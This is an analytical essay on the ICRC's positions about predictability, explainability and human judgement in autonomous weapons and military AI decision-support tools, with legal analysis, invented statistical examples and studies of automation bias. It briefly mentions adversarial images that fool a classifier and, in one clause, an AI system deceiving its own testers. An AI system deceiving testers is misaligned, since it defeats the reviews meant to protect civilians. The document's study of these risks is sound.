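# The ICRC's position on predictability, explainability and human judgement in military AI

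## The ICRC's role, its main documents and the law behind them

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in 1863, is a neutral humanitarian organisation that protects and assists the victims of armed conflict. In 2011 it first raised public concerns about autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets with no further human decision after a person switches them on. It addressed military AI as a whole in June 2019, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. Its position today has two main parts. The first is that people must make the judgements that the law of war requires and can't hand them to software. The second is that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest.

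The ICRC can't make its recommendations on military AI binding. In his speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, its president in 2021, told diplomats that states alone would decide whether to adopt new rules and what to put in them. He based the ICRC's advice on its legal expertise, its study of these weapons and its experience of working in wars. The ICRC, which takes no side in conflicts, also helped to bring about the Geneva Conventions, the treaties at the core of the law of war, and the 1949 versions give it a formal role.

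Governments listen to the ICRC. *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (Tucker, 2021) describes its "unique standing among governments". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably take their cues from it. The record since then is mixed. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's current president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to finish a treaty by 2026 (*Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*). States had yet to open negotiations when the two renewed their appeal in August 2026.

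### The rules of war that matter here

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. It consists of treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocol I of 1977, and customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC's fullest legal paper on these weapons, relies on five rules.

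Distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who is wounded, sick or surrendering. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a civilian bus qualifies only while it is used to carry troops to the front.

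Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Bringing down an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof would break the rule. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the attacker has to compare them before attacking.

Under the duty to take precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. If two weapons could destroy the same radar but only one lets an operator abort the strike, the commander may therefore have to use that one.

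Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that in their normal or expected use nobody can aim them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A contagious disease is one example, because it can spread from soldiers to civilians. A separate rule bans indiscriminate attacks, including those carried out with lawful weapons. The ICRC's example is an autonomous weapon that a commander sets to hit enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it too.

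Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to carry out a legal review, which determines in advance whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. If a drone's software keeps learning in service and this changes how the drone selects targets, the state has to review it again. Sweden and the United States set up such reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted. The 2019 edition of the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* also derives the duty from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which would extend it to states outside the Protocol. Some governments share that reading.

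### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors measure signs such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal. It fires when the readings match a target profile, which is a generalised set of signs representing, for example, one type of military vehicle. In the background paper to its position on these weapons, the ICRC (2021) offered a simpler test based on whether a person chooses the specific target.

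The definition doesn't require AI. It covers landmines, which the ICRC treats as rudimentary autonomous weapons, as well as the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship and the active protection systems that do the same for tanks. Air-defence weapons of this kind generally ran on simple, rule-based software when the ICRC wrote about them in 2019. A drone that flies itself but strikes only targets a person has chosen falls outside the definition, however advanced its navigation. The definition is deliberately broad because the ICRC's basic objection, that the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where, applies to a mine as much as to a drone with a neural network.

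Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system is a computer tool that gives analyses, recommendations or predictions to a person, who then decides. Both may use the same software. For example, a program that recognises tanks in camera images can steer a weapon or show a suggestion to an analyst. The difference is whether a person makes a decision between the program's output and the strike. If the system starts the attack itself, the ICRC regards it as in effect an autonomous weapon.

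Remote-controlled "sentry guns" at certain borders and bases already select human targets on their own, but as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise the shooting. The ICRC warned that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would be enough to remove human authorisation from many remote-controlled weapons.

Three more terms recur in the ICRC's papers. Predictability is how well a user can know in advance what a system will do in given circumstances, and with what effects. Reliability is how rarely the system fails or malfunctions. Explainability is how well a person can understand how and why the system got from a given input to its output. A buried mine, for example, can be reliable and explainable but still unpredictable. It may go off every time someone steps on it, and anyone can explain why it did, but the soldier who laid it doesn't know who will step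 on it.

### The June 2019 paper

In its 2019 paper, the ICRC accepted that more precise weapons may help to spare civilians, and it did not oppose military technology in general. It described its own uses of AI, such as scanning large volumes of data with software to work out what people in a conflict zone need. It was also exploring facial recognition to find missing persons.

The ICRC saw three areas of concern in warfare. One was autonomy in physical machines, particularly autonomous weapons, which it called an immediate concern. Another was cyber and information warfare. AI tools might search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks and launch counter-attacks automatically, or flood a war zone with false text, audio and video. The ICRC worried that this disinformation might lead to civilians being arrested, attacked or cut off from essential services.

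The ICRC thought the remaining area, decision-making, was perhaps the most far-reaching. Armed forces could use AI to help decide whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and even questions of nuclear strategy. The ICRC thought that faster and wider analysis of information might lead people to better decisions that spare civilians, or to worse ones and to violations of the law.

The paper's central argument is legal. IHL places its duties on people, who carry out the law and answer for violations of it. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements that depend on the context of each attack. The ICRC concluded that this responsibility "cannot be transferred to a machine, a piece of software or an ...". Any AI system that plays a part in an attack, including one that only gives advice, must therefore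 leave people able to make those judgements.

Few states reject the premises, and I find it hard to see who would, but they don't settle how early a person can make the judgement. An officer who switches on a warship's missile defence has also made a judgement, though an earlier and more general one. The ICRC partly answered this question later in 2019, when it wrote that combatants must make their assessments "reasonably proximate in time to the attack". In the same report, it conceded that states agree on the importance of human control but differ on what it means in practice.

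The ICRC also argued on ethical grounds that keeping people in charge of life-and-death decisions preserves "a measure of humanity" in war. In support, it cited the many statements of AI principles that companies, researchers and governments had recently issued, including those of Google and leading Chinese research institutes. These statements show wide support for human control in general terms, but most of them dealt with AI generally rather than its use in war, and a company's principles do not bind armies.

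The paper's most distinctive suggestion is that armed forces may have to build and use these systems so that decisions proceed at "human speed", rather than accelerating to machine speed, if people are to keep exercising judgement. Speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want these tools, and the ICRC acknowledged a tension between developing AI to do human tasks and keeping human beings central.

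### Why machine learning makes it harder

The second half of the ICRC's 2019 argument is technical. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules written by engineers as a conventional program does. The ICRC saw three limits in systems that work this way.

The first concern is unpredictability. Developers find it difficult to know what a machine-learning system has learned, or even when its training is complete. The system may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions, and this problem gets worse if it keeps learning after deployment. Surprising behaviour that is welcome in a board game may be unwelcome in a weapon.

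The next limit is the lack of explainability. Many of these systems are "black boxes", and in 2019 the ICRC judged that in many cases users could not understand how and why the system had reached its output. It later argued that an autonomous weapon this opaque is unlawful.

AI systems can also be biased. A system trained on too little data, or the wrong kind of data, will be skewed in its task, and good, representative data from armed conflict is scarce. Bias can also come from the weight a system gives to different elements of its data.

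In the paper's best-known example, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image-classification program labelled a "rifle", and a 3D-printed baseball that it labelled an "espresso". No person would make either mistake. The ICRC traced such errors to a further weakness, which computer scientists call the semantic gap, meaning that the program sorts images without any concept of what a turtle or a rifle is. The researchers set out to fool the program, so their success is weak evidence of how often a recognition system would go wrong by accident, and the news report that the ICRC cited dates from July 2018. The example better supports the ICRC's other point, that an enemy in wartime will also try to fool the system.

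The ICRC considered human control necessary but not enough on its own. The person in charge may not know what state the system is in when they step in, or may have too little time to act. They may also rely on the system's output even when other information calls it into question (automation bias), or shift responsibility onto the system, which the ICRC called the "moral buffer". The system therefore also has to be predictable, reliable, explainable and free of bias, and armed forces should test it rigorously in realistic environments before they use it.

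The ICRC later revised the paper for its journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*. In the June 2019 version, the ICRC had asked what level of supervision and predictability autonomous weapons required. The revised version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, replaced those questions with proposals for controls on the weapon, on the environment and on the way people and machines interact.

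### The documents since 2019

- 12 May 2021: the ICRC published its position on autonomous weapons, with a background paper, and asked states for new binding rules.
- 5 October 2023: Guterres and Spoljaric called on states to negotiate those rules and finish by 2026.
- March 2024: the ICRC gave its views on the subject to the UN in the *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, after the General Assembly had asked for such views in resolution 78/241.
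- September 2024: it issued a new edition of its report on the challenges that contemporary conflicts pose to IHL, with a part on autonomous weapons.
- April 2025: the *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* dealt with AI in the military domain more widely, including decision support.
- October 2025: the ICRC set out its legal analysis in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025). It posted a reissue with an executive summary in March 2026.
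- August 2026: it sent the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to the states that discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Their expert group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September.

The ICRC's main change in position came in its May 2021 document. Since 2015 it had urged states to agree on limits, but it had "left open" whether those limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practices. In 2021 it said it was convinced that they should be binding. It wanted new rules to clarify how existing law constrains autonomous weapons and to supplement that law where it falls short, including on the ethical concerns. Political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria could still help alongside a treaty.

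The ICRC's position became firmer in substance as well as form. In June 2019 it was asking states what level of predictability a weapon needs, and two years later it wanted them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36, named after the article on legal review, welcomed the ICRC's proposed structure of prohibitions and regulations as much as the call for new law. The ICRC's call was never for a ban on all autonomous weapons, a point that Laurent Gisel, head of its arms and conduct of hostilities unit, was still stressing to reporters in August 2026, according to *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026).

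A ban on only some weapons must define which ones it covers. Scharre told Defense One in 2021 that if the ICRC's recommendations gained support, the debate would turn to what the terms mean, starting with what makes an autonomous weapon "unpredictable".

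## Deciding whether an autonomous weapon is predictable enough to use

In the background paper to its 2021 position, the ICRC gave two reasons why the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict. First, the user of any autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, so the outcome depends on what comes within range of the sensors. Second, if the weapon uses AI, especially machine learning, people may be unable to work out how it gets from a sensor reading to a strike. For example, engineers can explain how a missile homes in on a known type of radar signal, although its user may not know which radar it will hit. If a neural network picks the targets instead, the user may also not know what kinds of object can trigger a strike.

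The ICRC had already separated these problems in a working paper for the CCW states, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Predictability in a narrow sense means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in a broad sense it means knowing the outcome. A mine is predictable only in the narrow sense. An opaque program may be predictable only in the broad sense, if engineers know from long trials what it will do but not how it does it. Much of the disagreement about the ICRC's position is over whether such test results are enough.

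### Why the ICRC calls it blind firing

The legal argument starts from the rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The user of an autonomous weapon can aim it only by choosing the target profile, place and time so that the right objects set it off, so the user has to anticipate what will trigger a strike. If the weapon is too opaque for that, the user can neither direct it nor limit what it does. In its 2025 legal paper, the ICRC called the use of such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing" and concluded that existing law prohibits it. An express treaty ban would clarify which weapons the prohibition covers.

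The ICRC's argument is most open to challenge where it infers unpredictability from opacity. The ICRC wrote in 2021 that machine learning makes it extremely difficult to understand "and, therefore, to predict and explain" how a weapon functions. But people often predict things they can't explain. Sailors relied on tide tables for centuries before anyone could say what caused the tides, and an opaque weapon with a long and varied test record might likewise be predictable.

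The ICRC says the user must know how the weapon's sensors work, what its target profile is, and what effects to expect in the circumstances, including the risk of error. This is less than the word "explain" may suggest. The ICRC compares it with what a commander needs to know about a precision-guided bomb. The commander doesn't need to read the bomb's code, but does need to know whether GPS or a laser guides it, because the enemy can fake GPS signals and smoke can block a laser. Even this level of understanding is hard to reach with a neural network, because it learns its target profile from examples and nobody has written the profile down.

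### The legal review

Reviewers apply the test before a state adopts the weapon, based on its normal or expected use. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) point out in *Algorithmic fog of war* that no weapon has ever been accurate all the time and that an isolated malfunction doesn't make one unlawful. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb.

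A weapon that keeps learning after activation poses a harder problem, because the version used in the war zone differs from the one that was reviewed. The state has a duty to review a changed weapon again, but no reviewer can do that in the middle of an attack. The ICRC therefore considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Freezing the software before each mission would avoid the difficulty but make the weapon less versatile. Not everyone thinks the law requires this. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, cites McFarland and Assaad, who found that learning in the field makes the review far stricter but doesn't automatically make the weapon illegal.

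The ICRC has similar doubts about complex swarms. Their members react to one another, so the group may behave in ways that nobody designed. Users could predict its behaviour only as probabilities that depend on the conditions they expect, and the ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. This part of the argument is not fully convincing, because artillery crews also rely on probabilities when shells scatter around the point of aim, and the ICRC itself asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty". A better reason for doubt is that a swarm's behaviour may change with anything it meets, whereas gunners have measured how shells scatter.

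The review's reliability depends on the quality of the tests and the people who carry it out. Kwik warned military lawyers in a presentation, *Risks to IHL Compliance* (2026), that applying abstract legal rules to complicated systems leads reviewers to overlook factors and make poor decisions. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that testers need a complete list of what can make an AI system go wrong, from enemy hacking to deception by the system itself. Testers are unlikely to have such a list for a battlefield.

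Reviewers can also approve a weapon conditionally, with instructions on where and when troops may use it. That works only if the developers have found and disclosed its weaknesses. During the Iraq war, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and Van Engers cite research that put much of the blame on developers' failure to look properly for weaknesses during the design phase, which left the operators unaware of them.

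### The decision to launch

Approving a weapon doesn't settle whether a particular attack with it is lawful. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use. Each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target, the ICRC treats this as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but the ICRC's reading follows from its view that people must make the legal assessment, since activation is the last moment they can do so. The CCW's rules on mines also provide a precedent, because several of them apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

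Under this reading, the commander must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of operation, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. If a commander activates the weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate, even if the weapon hits only tanks.

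Proportionality is harder still to judge, because the commander has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing where the strikes will fall or how many there will be. The ICRC accepts that commanders can take account of a purpose shared by several strikes. For example, if several loitering weapons, which circle until they detect a target, attack the radars of one air-defence system, each strike may count as part of the larger attack. Unconnected strikes must each be justifiable on their own.

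A commander could not examine every possible strike if almost anything might happen, so the ICRC proposes limiting the possible outcomes to few enough for a person to think through.

### How limits on use make the judgement possible

Restricting targets to military objectives by nature keeps the commander's judgement from going out of date. An enemy radar will still be a military objective in six hours, but troops staying in a hotel this morning may have left by the afternoon. Military objectives by nature are also easier to tell from civilian objects. A weapon that responds to the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers may well hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

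Limits on how long and over how large an area the weapon operates leave fewer things that can trigger it and less time for circumstances to change. A commander can find out who will be in one valley over the next hour, but not who will be in a whole province over the next week. A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage if the commander has missed something.

Using the weapon only where there are no civilians removes the danger that a civilian vehicle will trigger it or that civilians will be near a genuine target. The ICRC's 2021 examples of such places were the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, a fenced military compound and an air exclusion zone. This limit would probably constrain armed forces the most, since so much modern fighting takes place in towns.

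Supervision lets a person stop the weapon when the forecast is wrong, if the person can see what is happening, has time to act and doesn't trust the machine too readily. It also needs a communication link, and armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because such weapons keep working when the enemy jams that link. The ICRC partly allows for this by asking for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and, where supervision isn't possible, for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

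According to the ICRC's 2021 account, armed forces already followed most of these limits. They generally switched such weapons to autonomous mode for short periods, kept many of them fixed in place and supervised almost all of them. The ICRC was concerned that armed forces were moving towards mobile weapons that strike repeatedly over wider areas.

### An invented example

Suppose that testers send civilian vehicles past an autonomous anti-tank weapon 300 times, and it never fires at one. They can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is at most about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean passes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians estimate this upper bound with the shortcut 3/300.

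A commander now wants to leave the weapon active for a day beside a road that 500 civilian vehicles will use. A perfect test record is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, so the weapon could wrongly strike up to 5 of them on average. If the commander cuts the area and the time so that only 5 vehicles pass, that upper limit falls to 0.05, or about one wrong strike in every twenty such missions. To get the same figure for 500 vehicles through testing alone, testers would need about 30,000 passes without an error.

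The calculation assumes that the vehicles on the road are like those in the trials. It fails if snow covers them, if the enemy disguises its tanks as lorries and the testers retrain the weapon to match, or if a local model of bus resembles a tank. In that last case the errors would also be correlated, since every bus of that model might trigger a strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons can misclassify targets in this way under unfamiliar conditions.

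Limits on use still help when test results are misleading. If only 5 civilian vehicles pass, the weapon can't hit more than 5, however wrong the estimate was. With a cap of two strikes, it can't hit more than 2. This is a strong argument for the ICRC's approach of combining limits with a test of predictability. It also complicates the case for a ban based on opacity, because even a poorly understood weapon may have nothing civilian to hit over an empty stretch of sea.

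The law also sets no figure that the commander could use to judge whether 0.05 is low enough. In *Mystery Machines*, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found it unclear how anyone could measure or enforce thresholds for predictability and understandability. Boothby expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and suggests they may need different thresholds for different uses.

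### Explanation or tested performance

Kwik and Van Engers found no explicit ban on opaque AI in IHL, but they concluded that a fully opaque weapon could still violate IHL because nobody could properly review the weapon, foresee its effects or investigate its errors. In a later chapter, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), they argued that the law sets minimums for both performance and explainability, and that performance should come first once a weapon meets both. The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability?* (2024) summarises the trade-off behind this argument. Programs that people can explain are typically simpler and predict less well, so insisting on more explanation than the law requires could leave troops with a weapon that makes more mistakes.

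Wood goes further and argues that soldiers need predictability, while explanations mainly help designers and the people who fix faults. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the attack. If someone is supervising it, a short explanation may mislead and a full one may take too long. Wood cites an image program that "explained" why it had called a dog a Siberian husky by mapping the parts of the picture it had relied on. The map looked almost the same as the one it produced for calling the dog a transverse flute.

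Wood instead proposes treating an opaque weapon like a combat dog. A handler can't look into a dog's mind but learns from long training together when it will behave and when it won't. The analogy shows that people can sometimes predict behaviour they can't explain, but it fits the ICRC's hardest cases poorly. A handler is usually nearby and knows that one dog, whereas an armed force may launch hundreds of weapons out of anyone's sight, all running the same program with the same hidden fault. Wood also accepts that a well-trained opaque system could still act in "wholly unpredictable ways", and excludes weapons that learn in the field from the argument.

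The better case for explanation is that it could help reviewers find faults that tests miss. Boothby asks whether good test results are enough if the system may be getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. A program might recognise tanks in every trial because the tanks in its training pictures stood in mud, and then fire at a tractor in a muddy field. Test scores alone wouldn't reveal the fault unless the testers thought to include tractors in mud, but an engineer who could see what the program relied on might find it. In 2026 engineers still couldn't fully explain how a large neural network reaches its output, and Boothby considered it unclear how much progress they had made.

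The ICRC also wants explanations for the sake of accountability. In 2021 it argued that people who can't anticipate what will trigger a weapon also can't explain why it struck a particular person or object, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a violation. Kwik and Van Engers illustrate the problem with the case of Michael Coscia, an American trader whom a court convicted of manipulating markets with an algorithm. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would do this. If the program had instead learned to manipulate markets by itself while being optimised for profit, prosecutors might have been unable to prove intent. Commanders could similarly escape responsibility if a weapon is so opaque that they don't know what it will do.

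The ICRC's reading of the law partly avoids this problem. If activating a weapon without knowing what could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, investigators can find a violation without explaining the individual strike. A criminal court would still have to establish what the commander knew, and engineers would still need to know what caused the error to prevent another. Wood accepts that explanations help after something has gone wrong, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the commander needs one before launch. Wood's view that the commander does not is the stronger one, provided that the commander knows the conditions in which the weapon fails.

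### The claim that machines will do better than people

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller use the term "techno-optimists" for scholars who believe that autonomous weapons will eventually be able to comply with IHL and can make war less violent. On that view, a good enough safety record should outweigh the lack of an explanation.

The ICRC replies that comparing machines with people is a mistake, because people use autonomous weapons just as they use other weapons. It says the right comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who use autonomous weapons against targets they haven't specifically chosen. It argues that autonomy worsens every existing difficulty in anticipating a weapon's effects, and that armed forces can use new technology to improve accuracy while a person still picks the target.

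This corrects the comparison but doesn't settle its result. The ICRC offers no casualty figures, and the answer may vary by mission. A weapon that recognises a radar could well kill fewer civilians than shells fired at the radar's last known position, even though a person chose the shells' target. Boothby adds, in the ICRC's favour, that people can usually identify and learn from human errors, while an AI system's error may remain unexplained and happen again.

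### What the wording would ban

The ICRC has changed its wording in a way that affects this dispute. In 2021 it proposed banning weapons whose "effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The list of new rules at the end of its later legal paper, first issued in October 2025, refers to the system's "functioning and effects", although recommendations earlier in the same paper still mention only effects. Adding "functioning" broadens the proposed ban, so a weapon with well-tested effects but unknown inner workings might be allowed under the 2021 wording but banned under the later one.

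The scope of the ban can also depend on whether its wording uses "and" or "or". If people must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon, it would be illegal when any one of the three is missing. The executive summary that the ICRC added in December 2025 instead describes weapons that cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". That can mean that people can do none of the three, just as someone who can't read or write can do neither. The ICRC probably didn't intend to narrow the ban, since the list of rules in the same document keeps "and". But the weapon Wood defends, which its users can predict but not explain, would be illegal under the "and" wording and could be legal under the "or" wording.

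## Using AI decision-support systems without giving up human judgement

Although a decision-support system leaves the final choice to a person, it influences that choice "directly and often significantly", according to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 study by Arthur Holland Michel. That year the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, also published the report of an expert consultation on these systems. The ICRC drew on both for the 16 preliminary recommendations attached to its April 2025 submission to the UN. In most of them, it describes what developers and armed forces "should" do. It uses "must" for a few points, above all that people keep control and judgement in decisions that put life, liberty or dignity at risk.

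### An invented example

Suppose an army wants to find enemy fighters among the 10,000 residents of a town, 100 of whom are lawful targets. It has a program that scores each resident from phone records, movements and contacts, and flags the likely fighters. The program correctly flags 90 of the 100 lawful targets (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 residents (5%). Of the 585 people it flags, only 90, or about 15%, are lawful targets.

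The developer could still truthfully advertise the program as 95% accurate, because it sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 residents correctly. An officer who hears that figure may assume that each flagged person is 95% likely to be a fighter. That is wrong because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate produces far more false flags than there are fighters.

Checking each flagged person for 20 minutes would take 195 hours, or about three working days for eight analysts. At one minute each, a single analyst could finish in under 10 hours. Even the slower check has to be very accurate, because if the analysts clear 95% of the wrongly flagged people and keep all 90 fighters, about 25 civilians remain on the list, more than a fifth of the names left.

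### Designing, testing and reviewing the tool

The ICRC wants developers to build interfaces that don't overwhelm users and that let them challenge an output. An analyst who sees only a score of 0.87 has no basis for challenging it. If the screen also shows that the score depends mostly on calls to one number, and that the call records are three weeks old, the analyst can check whose number it is and may find that it belongs to the town's only doctor.

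The data should represent the place where the army will use the tool, including how its civilians live and move. A program trained on data from another war may have learned to classify people who change phones and sleep in a different house each night as fighters, when in the new location they may be families fleeing shelling. The ICRC also asks developers and users to reduce bias based on gender, ethnicity, disability and similar traits, partly by breaking data down by sex, age and disability. Good data can also become outdated quickly, because fighters will stop carrying their phones once they realise the phones give them away.

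Tests should include realistic civilian activity and an enemy who tries to deceive the system. If testers try the program in the example on 100 fighters and 100 civilians, it flags 90 fighters and 5 civilians, so about 95% of its flags are correct. In the town, where civilians far outnumber fighters, the same error rates mean that only about 15% of its flags are correct. The ICRC also wants developers to study how people use the tool, to test it again after any significant change or disappointing result in the field, and to tell users what the tests didn't cover.

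States must legally review a tool if it is part of a weapon or of the process for using one. The reviewers have to consider the users' habits as well as the software, so here they would need to know how many names each analyst must clear in a shift. For other tools that inform decisions on force or detention, the ICRC recommends a legal review, at least as good practice. It also asks states to develop tools specifically to protect civilians. For example, the army could use the same phone data to find out that 300 people are sheltering in a school.

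### From the decision to use it to the review afterwards

Before using an AI decision-support system, a military should decide whether it suits the task. The ICRC looks for a clear goal, good data and tests that match the task. "Find the fighters" is a much vaguer goal than "find this type of tank", because whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing at the time. A commander might reasonably use the system to decide where to send scouts but refuse to use it to choose whom to attack.

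The ICRC says armed forces must never build these tools into the command and control of nuclear weapons, or feed a tool's target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that target people autonomously. Under the second rule, the army in the example could not load the 585 faces into drones that hunt for those people on their own.

For permitted uses, the ICRC asks states to write procedures that account for the tool's risks, and to train users in how it works, where it fails and how people tend to over-rely on it. An analyst who gets a flag from the tool must check it against all other reasonably available information, and must not base a legal assessment on the output alone. The sources also need to be independent of each other. The ICRC warns that when several systems build on one another, an error in one can spread through the whole process, so two programs that agree may share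 the same error.

The ICRC also wants armed forces to preserve "tactical patience", the practice of waiting and watching before a strike, by slowing down at certain points. This applies the idea of "human speed" that the ICRC proposed in 2019. In the example, analysts might watch a house for a day before anyone decides whether to attack it.

Afterwards, the army should review whether the output was right, how the analysts responded to it and what happened to civilians, and it should be able to suspend the tool until any fault is fixed. If the army records every man it kills as a fighter, these reviews will miss the cases where the tool mistook a civilian man for one.

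If the army arrests the flagged residents instead of attacking them, it could lock up 495 people by mistake. The ICRC holds that only human authorities can properly decide whether to detain someone and for how long, taking into account circumstances such as age and health. If a detaining force uses AI, it must not worsen the treatment of detainees. Guards should stay in direct contact with detainees, which builds trust and helps staff notice problems early.

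### Why the ICRC is stricter about weapons

For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC argues that opacity can make any use unlawful, because the user can't tell what the weapon will strike. For decision support, it asks developers to "maximize" transparency and explainability but sets no minimum level of explanation below which a tool is illegal. The two are treated differently because people decide what to do with a support tool's output. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the risk from weapons as direct and the risk from support tools as indirect, since a tool's false identification causes harm only if people act on it. An analyst can treat an unexplained flag like an anonymous tip, which may be worth investigating but doesn't justify an attack.

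This reasoning fails if nobody investigates. The ICRC warns that a person who attacks solely on a tool's output is acting as a "human rubber stamp". Even then, the tool differs somewhat from an autonomous weapon, because the officer who approves the strike knows who will be attacked and where, and can consider whether children live in the house. But an officer who doesn't know why a name is on the list can't judge whether that person is a lawful target. Blanchard and Bruun also find that the distinction between the two kinds of system can blur, depending on how armed forces use them. The looser standard therefore makes sense only if the person approving the strike has other information and enough time to use it. Otherwise, there is a strong case for holding the tool to the stricter standard.

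Careful approval also can't correct for what the tool leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary automation bias. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the tool has already filtered out the alternatives, the commander can't compare them. In the example, an analyst who checks all 585 names perfectly still won't learn about the 10 fighters the program missed.

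### Do soldiers trust these tools too much?

Citing its 2024 expert consultation, the ICRC says that automation bias is particularly strong under pressure and stress. Recent experiments with military participants are less alarming. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting tool. It found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a program's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), writing as one of the researchers, describes what appears to be the same study. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, and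 that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they check its advice well enough, because the comparison was with their trust in human officers. Soldiers who trust those officers too much could trust the machine somewhat less and still trust it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested whether people follow wrong advice. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from an earlier nine-country experiment.

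Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public, but the advice was right in many of those trials. In trials where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences. The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate distrust. People were counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the figures seem to include people who were right from the start.

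Training may explain the cadets' better result, but the study can't prove it because the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). This supports the ICRC's request that developers tell users about the limits of their tests. But a short course may not be enough. The earlier experiment, by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

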